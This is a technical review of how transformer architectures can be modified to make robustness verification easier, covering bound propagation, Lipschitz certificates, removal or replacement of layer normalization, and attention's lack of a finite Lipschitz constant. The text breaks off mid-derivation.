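# Architectural changes that make transformers easier to verify

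## What does it mean to verify a transformer, and which of its parts get in the way?

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of items, such as the words of a sentence or the patches of an image, and computes a new description of each item from all the others. Large language models and many image classifiers are transformers. To verify such a network is to prove that its output has a stated property for every input in a given set. Testing is weaker because it covers only the inputs someone tried. Researchers most often try to prove robustness, which for a classifier means that small changes to the input never change the answer. Their interest goes back to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change a network's answer.

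A verifier is a program that attempts such proofs. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) describes verifiers for plain feed-forward networks as mature, practical tools and transformers as a much harder case. According to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026), there has been little work on verifying transformers so far. The models studied are also small. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first verifier for transformers and ran it on models of one to three layers. The paper left out BERT, a widely used pre-trained language model, because no technique at the time could verify it tightly.

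Some researchers respond by writing better verifiers, while others change the transformer itself, replacing operations that a verifier handles badly with ones it handles well. Whether a replacement helps depends on what each part of the network computes and on how the proof works.

### The transformer block

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer. A transformer splits its input into tokens and turns each one into a vector of numbers, called its embedding. Tokens are words or pieces of words in text, and small patches in images. The vectors then pass through a stack of identical blocks, each of which rewrites them. The original encoder has six blocks and vectors of 512 numbers. Each block contains an attention part and a feed-forward part.

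Attention mixes information between tokens. It multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which yields a query, a key and a value for that token. The score of token i for token j is the dot product of i's query with j's key, divided by the fixed number √dₖ, where dₖ is the length of a key:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √dₖ

A function called softmax then turns the scores of token i into positive weights that sum to one:

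aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + … + exp(sᵢₙ))

The output for token i is the average of all the value vectors under these weights. In matrix form the whole operation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

This is dot-product attention. The original transformer runs eight copies of it side by side in each block. Each copy has its own matrices and uses queries, keys and values of length 64. The block then joins the eight results and multiplies them by one more matrix.

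The feed-forward part treats every token separately. It applies a linear map, replaces negative numbers by zero (the function max(0, x), known as ReLU), and applies another linear map:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

Around each of the two parts runs a residual connection, which adds the part's input to its output. Layer normalization, an operation from *Layer Normalization* (2016), follows the sum, so that the result is LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x)). For a vector x with mean μ and variance σ², the formula is

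LayerNorm(x)ᵢ = γᵢ (xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + κ) + βᵢ

Training sets the gains γᵢ and the biases βᵢ. The small constant κ prevents division by zero, and *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives 10⁻⁶ as a typical value. In a classifier, the last step reduces the token vectors to one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

### The robustness question

Fix an input x₀ that the network assigns to class c. The perturbation set contains every input within a distance ε of x₀, measured in some norm: the Euclidean norm, for instance, or the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single coordinate. The margin of an input x is the gap between the score of class c and the highest score of any other class:

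m(x) = f_c(x) − max f_j(x), over all classes j other than c

The network is robust at x₀ if the minimum of m(x) over the perturbation set is positive. For images, the perturbation changes pixel values. A word can't be changed by a small amount, so verifiers for text perturb the embeddings of one or more words. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) points out that a proof of robustness over such a set also rules out every attack that swaps a word for a synonym whose embedding lies inside the set.

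Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard even for a simple ReLU network, as Shi and colleagues note, so most verifiers compute a lower bound on it instead. A positive bound completes the proof, but a negative one leaves the question open because the true minimum may still be positive. Liu and colleagues call that outcome a false alarm. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) defines a verifier as a procedure that either establishes robustness or returns "unknown"; only a complete verifier produces a counterexample whenever one exists. Repeating the attempt with larger and smaller ε gives a certified radius, a distance within which the prediction provably does not change.

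Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Certified accuracy at radius ε is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that a verifier has proved stable at ε. The definition requires correctness because a certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same, and a wrong answer can also be stable. Some published figures use a different denominator. In part of their experiments, Rezazadeh and Davoodi report the share of correctly classified images that they could certify, which is higher than certified accuracy whenever the model makes mistakes.

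### How a proof works

Bound propagation follows the perturbation through the network one operation at a time. The simplest version computes an interval for every internal value, starting from the range of each input coordinate and continuing layer by layer to the class scores. This takes little compute, but it ignores that many internal values move together. Tighter verifiers bound each value from above and below by linear functions of the input or of an earlier layer, so that opposite effects of the same perturbation can cancel. To do this, they need a line above and a line below each nonlinear function. For ReLU on an interval that contains zero, the upper line joins the two endpoints of the graph, and the lower line is either zero or x.

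Shi and colleagues compared both versions on sentiment classifiers for Yelp reviews, perturbing one word at a time and measuring the perturbation in the Euclidean norm. They also searched the whole vocabulary for the nearest word that flips the prediction, since no valid certificate can cover a radius larger than the distance to that word.

| Layers | Average certified radius, intervals | Average certified radius, linear bounds | Average distance to the nearest word that flips the answer |
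|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

The distance that interval bounds can certify shrinks by a factor of several hundred or more with each added layer. Linear bounds certify much larger distances, but these still fall from about half of the attack distance at one layer to 7% at three, although the attack distance hardly changes. These models already used a form of layer normalization that is easier to verify because it omits the division.

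A Lipschitz certificate skips the layer-by-layer work for each input. The Lipschitz constant L of a function F is the largest factor by which F can magnify the distance between two inputs:

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

Let F be the vector of class scores and measure distance in the Euclidean norm. The gap between two scores is the dot product of F with a vector that contains one 1, one −1 and otherwise zeros. The length of that vector is √2, so a perturbation δ can shrink the gap by at most √2 · L · ‖δ‖. The prediction is therefore safe as long as

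‖δ‖ < m(x₀) / (√2 · L)

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) derives this certificate and uses it in training. A margin of 3 certifies a radius of 3/√2, or about 2.1, if the Lipschitz constant L is 1, but only about 0.09 if L is 24. A large margin certifies nothing unless L is known, because doubling a network's scores doubles both the margin and L, which leaves the radius unchanged. For other norms, Brau and colleagues replace √2 with a different factor, which is 2 for ℓ∞.

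The constant L usually comes from multiplying the constants of the layers. A linear layer's constant is the largest singular value of its matrix, and ReLU's is 1. Three layers with constants 2, 3 and 4 therefore have a joint constant of at most 24. The true figure is often much lower, because consecutive layers seldom stretch the same direction most. The factor √2 can also be pessimistic. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) bounds the constant of each score difference directly instead of using √2 · L. Lipschitz certification is fast, because once L is known, each certificate takes a single run of the network. But L has to hold for every pair of inputs, including inputs that no user will ever supply.

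In exact encoding, the verifier translates the network and the negation of the desired property into formulas, and a solver checks whether any input satisfies them all. If none does, the property holds. Otherwise, the solver returns the input as a counterexample. The answer is exact because the method uses no relaxation, but the solver has to be able to express every operation in the network. According to *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026), linear arithmetic with case distinctions can express affine maps, comparisons, maxima and minima, and piecewise-linear functions such as ReLU. Even with just these operations, the running time can grow exponentially. Somani therefore proves statements about small parts extracted from a model, such as the part that chooses the right closing quotation mark, over a finite list of prompts.

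### Products of two uncertain quantities

All of these methods can already handle the feed-forward part, since it consists of linear maps and ReLU. Unlike feed-forward networks, attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the perturbed input.

Suppose one coordinate of a query is q = 1 + t and one coordinate of a key is k = 1 − t, where t is a perturbation between −1 and 1. Each ranges over [0, 2], so interval arithmetic puts their product in [0, 4]. The true product is 1 − t², which stays within [0, 1]. The upper bound is four times too high because interval arithmetic multiplies the largest q by the largest k, even though they occur at different values of t.

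Linear bounds preserve the dependence on t, but they fit products of two variables badly because the graph of such a product is a saddle and each bound is a flat plane. Shi and colleagues derive a lower plane whose error at any point is (q − q_min)(k − k_min). At the far corner, where q and k are both largest, the error is the product of the two interval widths, so doubling both widths quadruples the worst error. Liu and colleagues note that an equally valid plane exists on the opposite side of the saddle, and that neither plane is better everywhere. Each attention score in the original design sums 64 such products. The attention weights then multiply the values, which are also uncertain.

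The same multiplication also affects Lipschitz certificates. The product qk changes with q at rate k, and k has no upper limit, so dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. It does have one on any bounded region, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) collects the known bounds for that case, which grow with the size of the input and the length of the sequence. In an exact encoding, products of variables make the arithmetic nonlinear, and solvers are much slower on nonlinear problems than on linear ones.

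### Softmax

Softmax combines an exponential with a division, and each of its outputs depends on every token because every score appears in every denominator. Shi and colleagues bound it in steps. They bound the exponential with lines above and below, add up the results, bound the reciprocal of the sum, and multiply. The multiplication brings back the saddle problem. They also have to keep the lower line above zero, or the reciprocal would have no finite bound.

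Much of the looseness comes from treating the scores as independent. Suppose a token attends to two tokens and each score lies in [−1, 1]. Either weight can then reach 0.88, so a verifier that bounds the weights separately has to allow for a total of 1.76, although softmax weights always sum to 1. The verifier loses information even earlier, when it reduces the scores to a list of intervals. Rezazadeh and Davoodi prove how tight a bound computed from those intervals alone can be. A tighter bound has to use relations between the scores, or between scores and values, that the intervals omit.

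Softmax cannot be encoded exactly in linear arithmetic, which has no exponential function. Lipschitz certificates, by contrast, can handle softmax. Luo and colleagues prove that its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1/2, correcting earlier work that gave 1. Softmax on its own therefore shrinks differences between score vectors, and attention's sensitivity is unbounded because of the multiplications before and after softmax.

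### Layer normalization and the residual sum

In layer normalization, subtracting the mean is linear and causes no difficulty for any verification method. Dividing by the standard deviation is harder to handle because the standard deviation depends on the perturbed input. In bound propagation, its lower bound can approach zero, which makes the bounds on the quotient very wide. An exact encoding would need a square root and a division by a variable. The Lipschitz constant is affected most when a token's coordinates are nearly equal, because the division then magnifies tiny differences. Brau and colleagues note that this magnification grows without limit as the variance approaches zero. The constant κ added to the variance caps it at 1/√κ (for learned gains of 1), but with κ = 10⁻⁶ the cap is 1,000. One such layer in an otherwise 1-Lipschitz network would cut the certified radius for a margin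 of 3 from 2.1 to 0.002.

The residual sum x + f(x) is only an addition, so it is easy to encode exactly, and linear bounds pass through it without loss. It is harder to handle with Lipschitz bounds, where the general rule gives a constant of 1 + Lip(f). Even if every attention and feed-forward part had a constant of 1, each residual sum could double the total. The original encoder has twelve of them, so the bound would reach 2¹² = 4,096, not counting normalization, and a margin of 3 would certify a radius of about 0.0005. The rule can greatly overstate the constant. If f(x) = −x/2, the sum is x/2, which has a constant of 1/2, but the rule gives 3/2. Interval arithmetic can overstate the range of the sum in the same way, because it adds the ranges of x and f(x) as if they were unrelated.

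Which parts cause trouble depends on the method of proof. Replacing softmax with a piecewise-linear function could help a solver a great deal but do little for a Lipschitz certificate. Rescaling the residual sum helps with the certificate but doesn't make the solver's task any easier. Products and the division in layer normalization are the only operations in the block that obstruct all three methods.

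### Certifiable and robust are different properties

A network is robust at an input if no small perturbation changes its answer. It is certifiable if this can be proved by computation. Brau and colleagues call the two properties logically independent and give an example of each without the other. A model trained on heavily altered data may be very hard to fool, yet there may be no way to prove it. A linear classifier is trivial to certify because its distance to the decision boundary has a simple formula, but if its margins are tiny, so are the certified radii.

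Somani trained a transformer of about 8,000 parameters with a piecewise-linear substitute for layer normalization, then used a verifier to check whether small changes to its final internal vector could alter its decisions. For half of the inputs, the verifier returned "unknown" at every radius from 0.001 to 0.01, although no perturbation was found that changed a decision. A retrained model without normalization passed verification at all of these radii. Removing normalization made stability easier to prove, but the results don't suggest that the first model was easier to fool.

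A certified percentage always depends partly on the verifier, so it can change even when the network doesn't. Rezazadeh and Davoodi tested small attention models that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, with 16 image patches as tokens. They allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.03. CROWN, an established verifier based on linear bounds, certified 20.3% of the correctly classified images. A tighter treatment of softmax raised the share to 77.8%, although the models were no more robust than before.

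Changes to the architecture are harder to interpret because they alter both the network and the difficulty of the proof. When Shi and colleagues removed the division from layer normalization in a one-layer Yelp classifier, the certified Euclidean radius at the most sensitive word rose from 0.008 to 0.384, while the distance to the nearest word that flips the answer fell from 15.1 to 0.70. The shorter distance doesn't necessarily mean the new model is easier to fool. The standard model normalizes its embeddings at the start, so their overall scale has little effect on its output, and distances in the two models may not be in comparable units. The ratio of the certified radius to that distance within each model doesn't depend on the units, and it rose from about 0.05% to 55%.

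## What is gained and lost when layer normalization stops dividing by the standard deviation?

The simplest architectural change deletes a single operation. Shi and colleagues kept the part of layer normalization that subtracts the mean μ and dropped the division by the standard deviation σ. The result is centring-only normalization:

f(x)ᵢ = γᵢ (xᵢ − μ) + βᵢ

Without the division, layer normalization is a linear map plus a constant. Linear bounds pass through it without loss, a solver can encode it exactly, and its Lipschitz constant is at most the largest gain γᵢ in absolute value. After training, an engineer can multiply it into the next weight matrix, which removes the separate normalization step. The drawbacks depend on what the division did for the network, and they differ between small classifiers and large language models.

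### Why the bounds explode

Shi and colleagues bound the standard deviation one step at a time. They bound each centred value xᵢ − μ, square it, average the squares, add the small constant κ, and take the square root. Then they bound the reciprocal of the root and multiply it by the centred value. The squaring step causes trouble because its lower line must stay below the parabola and also be non-negative for the later square root. If the range of the centred value crosses zero, only the zero line meets both conditions, so that coordinate adds nothing to the lower bound on the variance.

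Suppose a token has four coordinates with centred values 2, −1, 0.5 and −1.5. The variance is (4 + 1 + 0.25 + 2.25)/4 = 1.875, so σ is about 1.37. If each centred value is uncertain by ±0.6, only the third range, from −0.1 to 1.1, includes zero. The smallest possible squares are then 1.96, 0.16, 0 and 0.81, which average 0.73, so the lower bound on σ drops to 0.86. If the uncertainty is ±2, every range includes zero and the lower bound falls to √κ, which is 0.001 for κ = 10⁻⁶.

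| Uncertainty of each centred value | Lower bound on σ | Upper bound on 1/σ | Upper bound on the first normalized value |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.37 | 0.73 | 1.46 |
| ±0.6 | 0.86 | 1.17 | 3.04 |
| ±2 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 4,000 |

The last column is absurd, because normalization limits the size of its output. Kan, Li and colleagues (2025) state in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* that the output lies on a fixed ellipsoid, whatever the input. With gains of 1 and biases of 0, the ellipsoid is a sphere of radius √D, where D is the number of coordinates. For D = 4, no normalized value can exceed √3, or about 1.73. A verifier that bounds the numerator and the denominator separately loses this limit. It could cap its bounds at the limit, but for a vector of 256 numbers the cap is about ±16, which is wide, and constant bounds do not capture how the output depends on the input.

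The interval calculation also overstates how far σ can fall. Suppose the token can move anywhere within a Euclidean distance of 2.31. Each centred value can then shift by 2, but the four can't all shift that far at once. The centred vector's length starts at 2.74 and can't fall below 0.43, so σ can't fall below 0.21. The reciprocal of σ therefore stays under 4.7, while the interval calculation allows 1,000. Linear bounds were supposed to preserve such dependencies between the values, but a lower line that is zero everywhere doesn't depend on the values at all.

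### The experiment on sentiment classifiers

Shi and colleagues trained one-layer and two-layer sentiment classifiers on Yelp reviews and on SST, a collection of sentences from film reviews. They built three versions of each classifier, one with standard normalization, one with centring only, and one with no normalization. The standard one-layer model has three normalization steps and the standard two-layer model has five. The certified radii are averages over ten correctly classified test sentences, again measured in the Euclidean norm with one word perturbed at a time. The word distance is the distance to the nearest word that flips the prediction.

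| Dataset, layers | Normalization | Clean accuracy | Certified radius | Word distance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 | standard | 91.7% | 0.019 | 15.4 | 0.13% |
| | centring only | 91.5% | 0.483 | 1.0 | 48% |
| | none | 91.4% | 0.447 | 0.9 | 49% |
| Yelp, 2 | standard | 92.0% | 0.002 | 15.5 | 0.016% |
| | centring only | 91.5% | 0.149 | 1.1 | 14% |
| | none | 91.5% | 0.154 | 1.0 | 15% |
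| SST, 1 | standard | 83.0% | 0.013 | 15.6 | 0.082% |
| | centring only | 83.2% | 0.454 | 0.66 | 69% |
| | none | 83.0% | 0.447 | 0.63 | 71% |
| SST, 2 | standard | 82.5% | 0.003 | 15.6 | 0.017% |
| | centring only | 83.5% | 0.315 | 0.63 | 50% |
| | none | 83.5% | 0.306 | 0.61 | 50% |

On one-layer Yelp, the certified radius grows about 25-fold and accuracy falls by 0.2 points, but the word distance shrinks from 15.4 to 1.0, so the raw radii aren't comparable. The word distance is between 15.4 and 15.6 in all four standard models, regardless of dataset and depth, and between 0.6 and 1.1 in the other eight. Such a clean split probably reflects the scale of the embeddings more than the sensitivity of the models. If so, the standard model's radius of 0.019 corresponds to about 0.0012 in the centring-only model's units, and the gain is closer to 400-fold.

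The largest truly safe radius lies between the certified radius and the word distance. For the centring-only model, it lies between 0.48 and 1.0, so the verifier certifies at least about half of it. For the standard model, it lies between 0.019 and 15.4, a range too wide to establish how tight the verifier's bounds are. The bounds may be extremely loose, or some vector much closer than 15.4 may flip the prediction, since the search tried only real words and most vectors in the perturbation set correspond to no word. A low ratio of certified radius to word distance therefore doesn't prove that the bounds are loose, although a high ratio does prove that they are tight. Looseness is the more plausible explanation here, given how the bound on σ collapses. Neither model's ratio shows which classifier is harder to fool.

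The accuracy differences are small. SST has 1,821 test sentences, so the standard error at 83% accuracy is about 0.9 points, and the two-layer model's one-point gain could easily be chance. Yelp has 38,000 test reviews and a standard error of about 0.14 points. The standard model is ahead on Yelp at both depths, by 0.2 and 0.5 points, and the larger difference may be real. A study of a transformer for lane-departure warning found no loss of accuracy from the same change.

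Models without any normalization match the centring-only models in both accuracy and tightness. So in networks this small, subtracting the mean contributes almost nothing, and removing the division accounts for nearly all of the gain. But the ratio still falls with depth in the centring-only models, so the division is not the only source of looseness.

### The Lipschitz constant of layer normalization

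Lipschitz certificates suffer from the same division, and here it is possible to state the damage exactly. For a differentiable function, the Lipschitz constant equals the largest norm of the Jacobian, the matrix of all its partial derivatives. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, use this fact to analyse attention, and it applies equally to normalization. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *LipsFormer*, compute the Jacobian of layer normalization as part of a redesign of the vision transformer. Without gains and biases, and with y standing for the centred vector, it is

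J = (1/σ) · (I − 11ᵀ/D) · (I − yyᵀ/‖y‖²)

Here I is the identity matrix and 1 is the vector of ones. The two brackets are projections, one of which removes any change that shifts all coordinates equally, while the other removes any change that only stretches y. A projection can't lengthen a vector, and these two leave most directions unchanged, so the norm of the Jacobian is 1/σ.

Qi and colleagues conclude that layer normalization is not Lipschitz because 1/σ has no upper limit. Their formula omits κ, a constant used only to prevent division by zero. Including κ caps the factor at 1/√κ, so the value of κ determines the guarantee. With κ = 10⁻⁶, the caps of the three normalization steps in a one-layer classifier multiply to a billion. Setting κ to 1 would reduce that product to 1, but tokens with a standard deviation well below 1 would then pass through almost unnormalized.

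Qi and colleagues instead drop the division. Their replacement, CenterNorm, is

CN(x)ᵢ = γᵢ · D/(D − 1) · (xᵢ − μ) + βᵢ

CenterNorm differs from centring-only normalization only in the factor D/(D − 1), which compensates for the slight shrinkage from removing the mean. For 256 coordinates, the factor is 1.004. It is also CenterNorm's Lipschitz constant while all gains are 1, as they are at the start of training. Training changes the gains, so a guarantee for the finished network requires limiting them, which Qi and colleagues mention as an option.

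Qi and colleagues wanted stable training, and they measured accuracy without running a verifier. They trained a network of 24 million parameters for 100 epochs on ImageNet-1K, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The network reached 81.6% accuracy with CenterNorm and 80.3% without normalization. With standard layer normalization, training did not converge. The gap of 1.3 points suggests that centring is worth keeping in a larger network, although it made no difference in the small sentiment classifiers. The failure of standard normalization is weaker evidence, because Qi and colleagues had also redesigned the network's attention and residual connections and trained it without warmup, the usual practice of starting with a very low learning rate.

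### What the division does for training

Most designers keep the division because it makes deep transformers easier to train. Most models since the original transformer use Pre-LN, which normalizes the input of each attention and feed-forward sublayer rather than the residual sum. This keeps each sublayer's input at a standard scale but does not limit the size of what the sublayer adds to the residual sum. A newer arrangement, Peri-LN, normalizes both the input and the output of each sublayer.

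Kan and colleagues prove bounds on how large the internal vectors of a trained model can become under each arrangement. For Pre-LN trained with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, the bound on their average absolute value after N blocks is proportional to (1 + C)ᴺ, where C depends on the strength of the penalty. If C were 0.5, the bound would grow by a factor of 58 over 10 blocks and 3,300 over 20. For Peri-LN, the bound is the starting size plus 2N(γ_max + β_max), where γ_max and β_max are the largest gain and bias of the output normalizations. Each block can add only a fixed amount because its normalized outputs lie on ellipsoids. These bounds are upper limits, so actual values may be smaller, but they match earlier observations that Pre-LN activations can grow exponentially with depth. Training gradients also grow in proportion to the activations under Pre-LN, but don't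 depend on activation size under Peri-LN.

Dividing by the standard deviation σ keeps a layer's outputs from growing, but it also magnifies gradients whenever σ is close to zero. Which effect dominates depends on the rest of the network. The stabilizing effect is therefore compatible with the claim by Qi and colleagues that layer normalization causes instability.

Centring-only normalization does not limit the size of activations anywhere in the network. This hardly matters in a classifier with one or two layers, because there is too little depth for growth to compound, so Shi and colleagues could not have seen the problem in their experiments. Meanwhile, designers of large models have been adding divisions. Kan and colleagues list Olmo 2, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 as users of Peri-LN, which has four normalization steps per block, compared with two in Pre-LN.

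### Removing normalization from a trained language model

A model may need the division during training but not afterwards. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, tested this on GPT-2 Small, a language model with 12 blocks and about 120 million parameters. The motive was mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network by breaking its computation into parts. Because normalization divides by σ, every component affects the scale of every other, which hinders interpretability in much the same way that it hinders verification.

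The method relies on an observation about σ, which varies little from token to token except at the first position and at the markers that separate texts. Heimersheim therefore replaced σ with its average, a fixed number σ̄:

(xᵢ − μ)/σ becomes (xᵢ − μ)/σ̄

This is centring-only normalization with a fixed scale. Switching all layers at once damages the model irreparably. Heimersheim switched one layer at a time and trained the model further after each step so it could recover. Heimersheim started with the inputs to the feed-forward parts, then switched the inputs to the queries and keys, then those to the values, which were the most sensitive, and finally the last layer. The exceptional tokens kept a separate constant until near the end. The procedure took about 500 million tokens of text and two hours on one GPU.

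Language models are usually judged by their loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability they give the correct next token. On OpenWebText, the text used for fine-tuning, the model without normalization had a loss of 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a control that had the same training but kept its normalization. On The Pile, a more varied collection, the losses were 2.900 and 2.850. That difference of 0.05 means that the model without normalization gives the correct token a probability about 5% lower, on geometric average. Heimersheim estimates that this is equivalent to shrinking the model from 117 to 93 million parameters, and doesn't expect developers of commercial models to accept such a drop in quality. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of sentence completion, accuracy fell from 30.0% to 29.5%, but a model this small scores barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

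*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. The larger models needed an extra training penalty that pushes the standard deviations of different tokens towards a common value. The table compares the models' losses on OpenWebText with those of controls trained for the same number of steps.

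| Model | With normalization | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | +0.067 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | +0.025 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | +0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | +0.025 |

The drop in performance doesn't grow with model size over this range, and longer fine-tuning doesn't remove it. Gradients also sometimes exploded during fine-tuning, most often while the normalization of the values was being removed, and some runs failed altogether.

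On the full Pile, GPT-2 XL without normalization has an average loss of 130, compared with 2.4 for the original. Its median loss is nearly unchanged, at 1.09 against 1.01, and 99.9% of its losses fall in a range similar to the original's. The remaining 0.1% of tokens must therefore have losses of around 100,000 on average. The problem disappears when Baroni and colleagues exclude texts with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, such as control characters. Removing the last normalization probably removed a limit on how extreme the output scores could become. This matters for verification because a verifier has to account for every input in its set, including those that barely affect an average over ordinary text.

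The models without normalization are also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the entropy of the predicted distribution, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens, fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Overconfidence widens the margin, but widening it by scaling up all the scores does not increase the certified radius.

A fixed scaling factor is easier to verify than a variable one, but it can still be large. When Somani applied the method to a model of GPT-2 Small's size, the averages that replaced σ ranged from about 0.03 in the early layers to 0.3 near the output. Dividing by these averages magnifies differences by a factor of roughly 33 in the early layers and 3 near the output, before the gains are applied. Standard normalization has a far higher worst case, but multiplying such factors across layers would still produce a very large Lipschitz bound. Replacing σ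 with a constant helps bound propagation and exact encoding more directly than it helps a Lipschitz certificate, which also needs small weights.

A compromise is to keep only the last normalization step. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) describes GPT-2 models of all four sizes that do this, using the last step to fix the scale of the output. Their losses are in the same range as those of Baroni and colleagues' models. The final division is the least harmful one for a verifier because dividing all scores by the same positive number can't change which of them is highest. If no bias terms follow the division, a proof about the prediction can ignore it. Developers may also adopt the change for speed, since removing the normalization inside the blocks made text generation 14% to 18% faster in one test.

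Heimersheim and Baroni et al. tested language-model loss and interpretability methods, and their results show that a capable model can work without the division. Neither ran a verifier, so their results don't show how much easier such a model is to verify.

### Squashing functions in place of normalization

A different replacement limits the size of the output without computing any statistics. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) introduced Dynamic Tanh:

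DyT(x)ᵢ = γᵢ tanh(αxᵢ) + βᵢ

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that is nearly straight around zero and levels off at −1 and 1. Training sets the number α, which controls how soon the curve levels off. The design imitates the overall shape of the input-output curve of real normalization layers, which pass small values almost linearly and squash extreme ones.

Dynamic Tanh has a clear advantage over layer normalization for bound propagation, because each output depends on a single input coordinate and verifiers, including the one by Shi and colleagues, have long had good linear bounds for tanh. The steepest slope of tanh is 1, so the Lipschitz constant is |α| times the largest gain, which can be read directly from the trained weights. Unlike centring-only normalization, Dynamic Tanh also keeps every output within fixed limits, which may prevent failures like that of GPT-2 XL on rare tokens.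 It helps exact encoding less, because linear arithmetic can't express tanh.

*Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) reports a large search over functions of this type. The best was Derf, erf(αx + s), where erf is a rescaled version of the cumulative normal distribution and s is a learned shift. Derf outperformed layer normalization, Dynamic Tanh and RMSNorm, a common variant of layer normalization that doesn't subtract the mean, in tests on image recognition, image generation, speech and DNA sequences. The slope of erf peaks at 2/√π, or about 1.13, so its Lipschitz constant is almost as easy to control as that of tanh.

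*On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives Dynamic Tanh from RMSNorm by separating the coordinates. It also proposes DyISRU, a related function that treats outliers more like normalization does. These functions are the most promising answer to the accuracy problem, since they can apparently replace normalization from the start of training without reducing accuracy. But the evidence for them is about accuracy, and their benefit to a verifier has so far only been inferred from their formulas.

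### A normalization that a solver can encode

Somani needed a model that a solver could encode exactly, which rules out both σ and tanh, and tried two approaches. The first was a new operation, Signed L1 BandNorm, which controls scale using only piecewise-linear steps. It subtracts the mean and separates the positive values from the negative ones. If the total on either side is too large or too small, it adjusts that side towards a permitted band. It then recombines the two sides, subtracts the mean again, and applies gains and biases. The second approach was to train with ordinary layer normalization and remove it afterwards by the method of Baroni and colleagues.

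Removal did better than BandNorm on both loss and provability. In a GPT-2-sized model trained from scratch on OpenWebText, BandNorm raised the loss by 0.184, from 3.134 to 3.318. Somani applied removal to a variant of the model that also had easier substitutes for softmax and the activation function, and the loss rose by 0.0087, from 3.1969 to 3.2056. The two increases aren't strictly comparable, because removal involved 5,000 further training steps on about 1.3 billion tokens, and Somani compares the result with the model before those steps, not with a control that had the same extra training. In the experiments of Baroni and colleagues, fine-tuning alone lowered the loss of every GPT-2 model on the same dataset by 0.04 to 0.09. The true increase from removal may therefore be larger than 0.0087, although it would have to be about twenty times larger to match BandNorm's.

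BandNorm is hard to verify because it has many linear pieces. Somani's verifier first tries to show that a perturbation stays within a single piece, then checks the decision there. If the perturbation crosses into another piece, the verifier returns "unknown", even though BandNorm is continuous and the decision may not be close to changing. This is why the verifier returned "unknown" for half of the inputs to Somani's 8,000-parameter BandNorm model. An earlier model with the same design passed every check at a radius of 0.01, so whether a proof succeeds can depend on the random seed of the training run.

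Without normalization, the last step from the internal vector to the scores is affine, and the certified radius has an exact formula. Let y be the chosen token and t a competitor, let u_y and u_t be the weight vectors that produce their scores, and let m_t be the gap between those scores. If every coordinate of the final internal vector can change by up to ε, the gap can shrink by at most ε times the sum of the absolute differences between u_y and u_t. The radius is therefore

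ρ = min over t of m_t / ‖u_y − u_t‖₁

Any larger perturbation set contains a vector that produces at least a tie, so this is the exact radius, not just a lower bound. The encoding is also smaller without normalization. For the same five-connection circuit in the small model, Somani counts about 66,000 logical assertions per connection without normalization and about 113,000 with BandNorm.

These proofs are narrower than those of Shi and colleagues, who perturb the input and bound the whole network. Somani perturbs only the last internal vector of an extracted circuit, where no nonlinear steps remain once the final normalization is removed. Attention is still the obstacle in the rest of the GPT-2-sized model. With vectors of 768 coordinates, the products of queries with keys and of attention weights with values made direct encodings of the extracted circuits intractable, even after every division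 was removed.

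## Why is dot-product attention not Lipschitz, and what does distance-based attention change?

Dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, as Kim and colleagues proved. A Lipschitz certificate for a transformer that uses it therefore has a radius of zero, however large the margin, even if the division is removed from layer normalization. Kim and colleagues also designed a replacement, L2 attention, which scores two tokens by the distance between their query and key vectors. L2 attention has a finite Lipschitz constant, but the known bounds on it are too large for a useful certificate in a deep network.

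### The proof in one dimension

Suppose that each token is a single number and that all the weights equal 1. The score of token i for token j is then xᵢxⱼ, and the output for token i is a weighted average of the tokens:

fᵢ = Pᵢ₁x₁ + … + PᵢₙxN, where Pᵢⱼ = exp(xᵢxⱼ) / (exp(xᵢx₁) + … + exp(xᵢxN))

The derivative of this output with respect to the token's own value has three terms:

∂fᵢ/∂xᵢ = Pᵢᵢ + Varᵢ + xᵢPᵢᵢ(xᵢ − fᵢ)

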